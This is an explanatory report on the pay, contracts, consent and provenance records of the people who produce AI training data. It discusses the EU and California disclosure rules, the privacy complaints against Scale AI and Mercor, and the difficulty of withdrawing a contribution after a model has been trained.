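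For *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla for testing AI systems, the same doctors wrote reference answers and rated answers. They earned 20 taka per written answer and 5 taka per rating. An answer took two to three minutes to write, so writing paid 400 to 600 taka an hour. Across both tasks they averaged 360 to 450 taka an hour, roughly $3 to $4, which suggests that rating paid somewhat less. The researchers set these rates, using government doctors' pay as a benchmark, so the difference is weak evidence of what a market would pay for each task.

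The other project, *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), hired students to annotate documents under two kinds of contract. Student assistants on the research group's staff earned €13.52 an hour, or €15.21 if they had a degree. Four other students on short service contracts got a flat €912.60 for an estimated 50 hours, or about €18.25 an hour. On the estimated hours, the contractors earned 20% to 35% more than the assistants, but they carried the risk that the work would take longer. At 60 hours, they would have earned €15.21 an hour, the same as an assistant with a degree. The researchers had also chosen to pay above the standard rate, so the premium doesn't come from the type of contract alone.

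Location seems to matter far more than either difference. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid crowdworkers in the US and UK $12 an hour to label quotations. *CrossNews-UA* (2025) paid crowdworkers 26 cents to compare two news articles, a rate set to match Ukraine's minimum wage of $1.12 an hour. Both groups judged short texts through online platforms, but the first group's target rate was almost 11 times the second's. Living costs and differences between the tasks explain part of the gap, but the workers' category explains hardly any of it.

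### One hour of four kinds of contribution

The table gives US figures. They come from different years and kinds of sources, so only the large differences mean much.

| One hour of | Pay | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voice acting | About $275 | The $1,102 union fee for a four-hour game session, from the contract SAG-AFTRA offered during its strike |
| Expert answer-writing | $50 to $65 for coding, $25 to $28 for language | HireArt's ranges for specialist labelers, which aren't limited to writing answers |
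| Rating | $15 | The median in the Communications Workers of America survey, which covers many kinds of data work |
| User feedback | $0 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms |

The voice actor earns about 18 times as much per hour as the rater, but the hourly rate exaggerates the difference because actors don't work every day. An actor with one session a month would earn $13,224 a year, while the survey's median worker would earn $22,620. The session fee also reflects scarcity and decades of union bargaining. Linnea Sage had no union contract for her Fiverr job and was paid $400 in total.

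The category has a clearer effect on what people are paid after the session. Mara, the hypothetical game performer, earns additional pay from the generated lines and none from the monster, though her skill, employer and union are the same. But the category isn't fully separate from bargaining power, because the union and the companies negotiated the definition of a replica. Registration in the Anthropic case is a better test of the category's effect, because nobody negotiated the registration deadlines for the settlement, though authors with careful publishers were probably more likely to meet them.

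Skill and scarcity seem to explain most of the pay gap between expert answer-writing and rating. HireArt's coding specialists earn about twice as much as its language specialists, though both do the same general kind of work. No figures show that buyers pay more for answers because copyright can protect them.

Whether employee status raises raters' pay is still uncertain. A good test would compare the same raters' pay on the same tasks before and after a platform started treating them as employees. Scale AI's settlement doesn't allow that comparison because it left the raters' status unresolved. Minimum wage law could do a lot for people who spend hours waiting or training without pay, but very little for a coding specialist who already earns $60 an hour.

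Rating and user feedback are the most similar pair in the table, but the feedback clause only partly explains why raters are paid and users aren't. Platforms also pay raters because they need people who will keep rating for hours, while millions of users will click a thumbs-up for free. If a court ruled that rating a recipe was work, OpenAI would probably remove the button rather than pay users $15 an hour to click it.

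## Do records of training data show the people behind it?

Dana can object to a use of her work, or ask for a share of the money, only if someone can connect the work to her. Public records of training data rarely make that possible. They describe datasets by size, type and source, and the leading developers say at most a sentence or two about their data workers. But the platforms that hire those workers hold a lot of information about them.

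### One comparison, fully recorded

Take the afternoon comparison for which Dana earned $6. A full record of its provenance (where it came from and on what terms) would answer six questions:

1. Who judged? Dana, under an account number, a fluent English speaker with no training in counseling.
2. Under what contract? The platform's standard terms for independent contractors.
3. What did she agree to? Assigning her rights and letting the platform's client train on her choice.
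4. What did she earn? $6 for 12 minutes.
5. What changed later? Two other raters preferred reply A, so the platform delivered A as the majority choice.
6. Which models used it? A reward model, the chatbot that learned from its scores, and any later model that learned from the chatbot's answers.

The fifth answer matters more than it may seem. Without it, someone studying the dataset would conclude that all three raters preferred A.

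Some union contracts provide limited disclosure through usage reports for game replicas and notice of certain training licenses, but neither covers labels. The general rules come from the European Union and California.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form and the reasons for it. Regulators have been able to enforce this requirement since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

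The summary must cover every stage of training, so it includes human feedback. The same kind of judgment goes in different sections of the form depending on who made it.

| Who chooses between two replies | Section | What the developer must disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ChatGPT user at home | 2.4, user data | That it trained on user data, from which products, and whether it was text, audio or something else |
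| Dana, in work the developer commissioned | 2.6, other sources | A description in the developer's own words |
| Raters whose finished dataset a vendor sells | Probably 2.2.2, private datasets | A general description, and the dataset's name if it is publicly known |
| Another AI model | 2.5, synthetic data | The model's name, if it is on the market |

A developer that replaces Dana with a commercial AI model therefore has to name the model, but one that keeps her doesn't have to disclose how many people like her it used, where they live or what they earned.

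Commissioned recordings can also fall into several sections. If a performer licensed them commercially, the developer only has to tick "yes" and "audio". If the developer recorded the performer itself, they probably belong in section 2.6. If they are in a free public dataset, the developer has to name that dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type. The 13 studio speakers in BanglaBox recorded about 364 hours. A developer with a million hours of audio from public datasets would have to name a dataset only if it had more than 30,000 hours, about 82 times as much.

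The Commission asked for little detail about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the license and already know about it. This makes sense for a newspaper that negotiated with OpenAI, but less for Dana, who has a contract with a platform and may never learn which developer bought her work.

### How developers filled in the form

Section 2.6 of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has two sentences. OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that "experienced professionals" helped make examples of knowledge work. It doesn't mention ratings or rankings. The Commission's form offers only "yes" and "no" in the section on commercial licenses, but OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked it.

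In its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text and images in its training corpus. But in section 2.6, where the Commission expects developers to report human labels they commissioned, Anthropic mentions only the physical texts it acquired. Readers can't tell how many of the preferences came from users, data workers or other models. In the section on user data, Anthropic mentions feedback buttons and says it may use data from its employees' use of unreleased models. Those employees are the only workers the summary identifies. On a separate privacy page, Anthropic lists data that "crowd workers provide" as a training source.

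Thin forms like these are common. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grades the summaries from A+ to F. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries by early December 2026, and the researchers believed another 46 models should have had one. GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 got C and D+. The best grades went to small developers such as Pleias, a French company. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the form requires a list of the most important ones.

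A good grade doesn't mean that a developer described its workers well, though. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, explain that the grades come from 242 checks, of which 46 cover scraped data and 28 cover commissioned labels and synthetic data combined.

### California's twelve items

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required a similar summary for generative AI systems released in 2022 or later. *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 items for the summary, including the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, the dates of collection and any use of synthetic data.

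Labels come up only once, where developers must describe the types of data points in their datasets, which for labeled data "means the types of labels used". A developer could describe Dana's work completely as "choices between two answers". Another item requires "the sources or owners of the datasets", but Dana's contract transferred whatever rights she had. That transfer ended her copyright claim and made the platform or its client the owner, so she does not appear in the public record.

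OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in fewer than 300 words. It mentions human trainers in part of one sentence and doesn't describe any types of labels. Anthropic's early filing was also general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues from the filing's formatting that a chatbot wrote it. Inflection AI, a smaller company, gives slightly more detail about commissioned work. Its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) separates the datasets it commissioned from those it generated with AI, but doesn't identify who made them.

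Courts may not allow California to require even this much disclosure. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law forced it to speak, was too vague, and would take its property without compensation by exposing its trade secrets. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's complaint that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". California replied that the summaries are factual product information, which states have more freedom to require, and that xAI had not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.

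Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI. The decision was preliminary, and the law firm Jones Walker (2026) pointed out that he did not rule the law constitutional. xAI appealed. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a judge at the November hearing asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, and the court had not ruled by November 28. xAI has meanwhile published a summary in similarly broad terms.

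The CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a policy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it got from other people. The objection is reasonable on grounds of fairness, but it doesn't quite answer xAI, because a list of data sources can be a trade secret even if all the data came from others. Still, xAI can't easily call a summary as short as OpenAI's a roadmap. The case matters to data workers mainly because it might affect later disclosure requirements. If California wins, its legislature could add items about labor, but if xAI wins, a law requiring companies to disclose pay and contract terms would probably face the same challenge.

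### What audits and worksheets add

In 2023 Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced more than 1,800 public text datasets back to their creators. Popular hosting sites omitted the license for more than 70% of the datasets, and when they listed one, it was wrong more than half the time. In the initiative's later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets, fewer than a third had restrictive licenses, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets came with limits on commercial use. BanglaBox has the same problem on a small scale, since its speakers ruled out commercial use but its published license allows it.

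Correct licenses would help developers avoid lawsuits, but a license only covers what a recipient may do with the data. It doesn't record what the annotators agreed to or earned. For that, researchers have proposed worksheets that dataset makers fill in. Gebru and colleagues included questions about who collected the data and how they were paid in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. CrowdWorkSheets, by Díaz and colleagues (2022), concentrates on annotators. Its questions include:

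- which parts of the task are subjective, and whose perspectives the labels should capture
- how the makers chose annotators, and whether they considered their backgrounds
- what the annotators earned, and which pay standard the makers used
- whether the makers kept individual answers or only the majority's
- whether annotators knew how the makers would release the data, and whether they can withdraw their answers later

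The table compares the three schemes with the full record of Dana's comparison.

| Question | EU template | AB 2013 | CrowdWorkSheets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who judged? | Only if the developer volunteers it | Sources or owners of the dataset | Yes, as a group |
| Under what contract? | No | Only whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Partly |
| What did they agree to? | No | No | Partly |
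| What did they earn? | No | No | Yes |
| What changed later? | Only the removal of illegal content | Cleaning and other processing | Yes |
| Which models used it? | Yes, because each summary covers particular models | Only in general terms | No, though makers may plan to track uses |

The worksheets are the most informative records, but they are the least used for commercial models because nobody has to fill them in. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's EU summary answers the pay or consent questions. Academic researchers disclose more. They published pay rates for the Bangla medical questions and the Ukrainian news comparisons, partly because reviewers and conferences expect them. In principle, a developer could complete a worksheet for each batch of labels it commissions and attach it to section 2.6 of its EU summary, where the Commission allows extra information.

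### The records that platforms do keep

On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. The complaints concern Outlier, the platform in the McKinney case. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026).

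Noyb's complaints against Scale AI allege that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that these recordings could be turned into a video replaying a whole session, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026). Workers also have to send an identity document and a video of their face to a verification company, Persona, and allegedly have to repeat the check without explanation. Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) reports a further allegation by noyb that pixels, small pieces of code that report visits to advertising companies, from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook were running while people worked.

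Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day. It said it discloses these practices and that contributors agree to them, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). No regulator has found that the company broke the law.

Scale AI could reasonably argue for some identity checks. A client that pays for a chemist's judgment wants to know that a chemist is doing the work, and people do sell access to verified accounts. But in Europe, a worker's agreement is a weak defense when refusing means losing the job, as the Netflix dispute showed, and the rules for biometric data are stricter still. Replayable sessions and advertising pixels would be harder to justify as identity checks.

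The complaints also allege that Scale AI left data requests unanswered, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). This may matter most for provenance, because an access request is the only legal way a worker might get something like the six answers. European law seems to cover the ratings too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data and also relate to the examiner, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies is a lot like marking a script.

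A company with a base in the EU deals mostly with one country's regulator. Scale AI has no base there, so each of these four regulators can act against it on its own. This may help the workers, though the lack of a European office could make a fine difficult to collect.

American access requests have not worked much better. Researchers at two California universities asked OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others for their personal data under the state's privacy law. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* calls the replies thin and reports that none addressed the request for generative AI training data.

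### Mercor's job interviews

In 2026 Mercor faced at least seven class actions within a few weeks over a data breach at another company. The breach allegedly exposed contractors' recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) describes a further suit in California that goes beyond the breach. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients, passed along background checks, and used recorded interviews to train AI models. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated.

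If the claim about interviews is true, even applicants whom Mercor turned down supplied training data. They would have thought of the recording as part of a job application, and would have no contract, no pay and probably no idea that they were contributors. Under European law's purpose limitation rule, a company that collects personal data for one purpose can't freely use it for an incompatible one. California has a similar but looser rule.

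### Work from past jobs

Another allegation against Mercor is that it trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. A project that Wired reported on in January 2026 raised the same problem. OpenAI and Handshake AI, a company that recruits data workers, were asking contractors to upload actual documents, spreadsheets and presentations from their current and previous jobs, after removing confidential and personal details. OpenAI wanted to compare its AI agents with human professionals on real tasks. An intellectual property lawyer told Wired that OpenAI was taking a great risk by trusting contractors to decide what was confidential.

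Suppose Ravi, a former consultant, uploads a spreadsheet he built in 2023 to set room prices for a hotel chain. At least four parties have an interest in it.

| Part of the file | Who has a claim |
| --- | --- |
| The spreadsheet's text and design | Ravi's old employer, as the legal author |
| The hotel's costs and margins | The hotel, and the employer that promised to keep them secret |
| A tab listing frequent guests | Each guest, under data protection law |
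| Ravi's knowledge of how to price a room | Ravi |

Ravi can delete the guest data and change the hotel's name in a few minutes. That doesn't make the copyright his, and a competitor might still recognize the margins. He could safely sell only the last item in the table, a new spreadsheet for an invented hotel. Building one takes longer, and the buyer may trust it less because it doesn't come from real work.

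The risk falls mostly on Ravi. Platforms commonly require contractors to promise that they have the right to submit what they upload, so if the old employer sues, OpenAI can point to his promise. The provenance record would also be wrong, because it would list him as the source of a file that belongs to someone else.

The EU template might not reveal any of this. It covers data used in training, so a company that uses Ravi's file only to test a model doesn't have to mention it. If OpenAI later trained on the file, it could describe the file accurately enough as data from an experienced professional.

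### Why withdrawal is hard after training

Suppose that Dana changes her mind. The platform can delete her comparison from the dataset in seconds, but removing its influence on a chatbot takes much more work:

1. The developer retrains the reward model without her choice.
2. It repeats the reinforcement learning with the new reward model, because the old scores shaped the chatbot.
3. It repeats the safety tests, since the result is a different model.
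4. It finds every later model that learned from the old chatbot's answers and decides whether to retrain those too.

The last step may be impossible in practice. OpenAI used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to make synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. If Dana's choice had helped train GPT-5.4, it would have slightly affected GPT-6 Astra, even though her comparison was never in GPT-6 Astra's training data.

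Computer scientists have looked for cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the data into parts, training a separate small model on each, and combining their predictions. With 50,000 comparisons in 20 parts, deleting one comparison means retraining one small model on 2,500 comparisons. But if 20 people each withdraw one comparison at random, the expected share of the parts that needs retraining is:

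1 − (19/20)²⁰ ≈ 64%

So the saving mostly disappears once more than a few people withdraw. Splitting the data also tends to make the model less accurate, and the method changes only the reward model, not the chatbot. Other techniques adjust a finished model so that it acts as if it had never seen certain data, but researchers can often recover some of that data.

Regulators can order stronger measures. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2024 that they could order a company to retrain or erase an unlawfully trained model. These orders are for companies that broke the law. If Dana's consent was valid, European law lets her withdraw it, but withdrawing it doesn't make the earlier training unlawful.

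It seems reasonable to treat withdrawal differently for different contributions. Dana's choice is one of 50,000, and a model retrained without it would probably differ from the old one less than two models trained on identical data differ from each other. Each studio speaker in BanglaBox recorded about a thirteenth of the studio audio, and anyone might recognize the speaker's voice in the output. If one of them withdrew, the developer should at least remove that voice, even if this takes some money or effort. For most contributors, a right to stay out of the next training run would be practical. OpenAI has published separate summaries for five versions of its GPT models since July, so the next run usually comes soon.

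### Trade secrets and the annotators' own privacy

Developers have good reason to keep parts of a provenance record secret, because a rival that knew a company's vendors, its rubrics and how many comparisons it bought in each subject could copy its strategy. They have much less reason to hide workers' pay, contract type and country. The workers already know these details, and recruiters such as Mercor and HireArt publish pay figures to attract applicants. A developer could report that between 2,000 and 5,000 people rated its model, that most were contractors, and what the median worker earned in each country, without revealing what it was trying to teach the model.

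The workers' privacy is a more serious limit. Anthropic's summary lists Breton, which has few speakers, among the languages in its training data. If a developer hired four people to rate answers in Breton and published their ages and home regions, neighbors could probably work out who they were. Someone who spent months labeling sexual abuse may not want a future employer to know. Published statistics should therefore describe groups, and leave out any group so small that its members could be identified.

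Dana's own record could stay between her and the platform, which already has the answers to the first five questions because it wrote the contract, paid her and checked her work. The developer would only have to send back the names of the models it trained on each batch. But the platform would have to keep the link between her name and her answers for as long as she might ask for the record. The longer it keeps that link, the more a breach like the one in the Mercor suits could expose.
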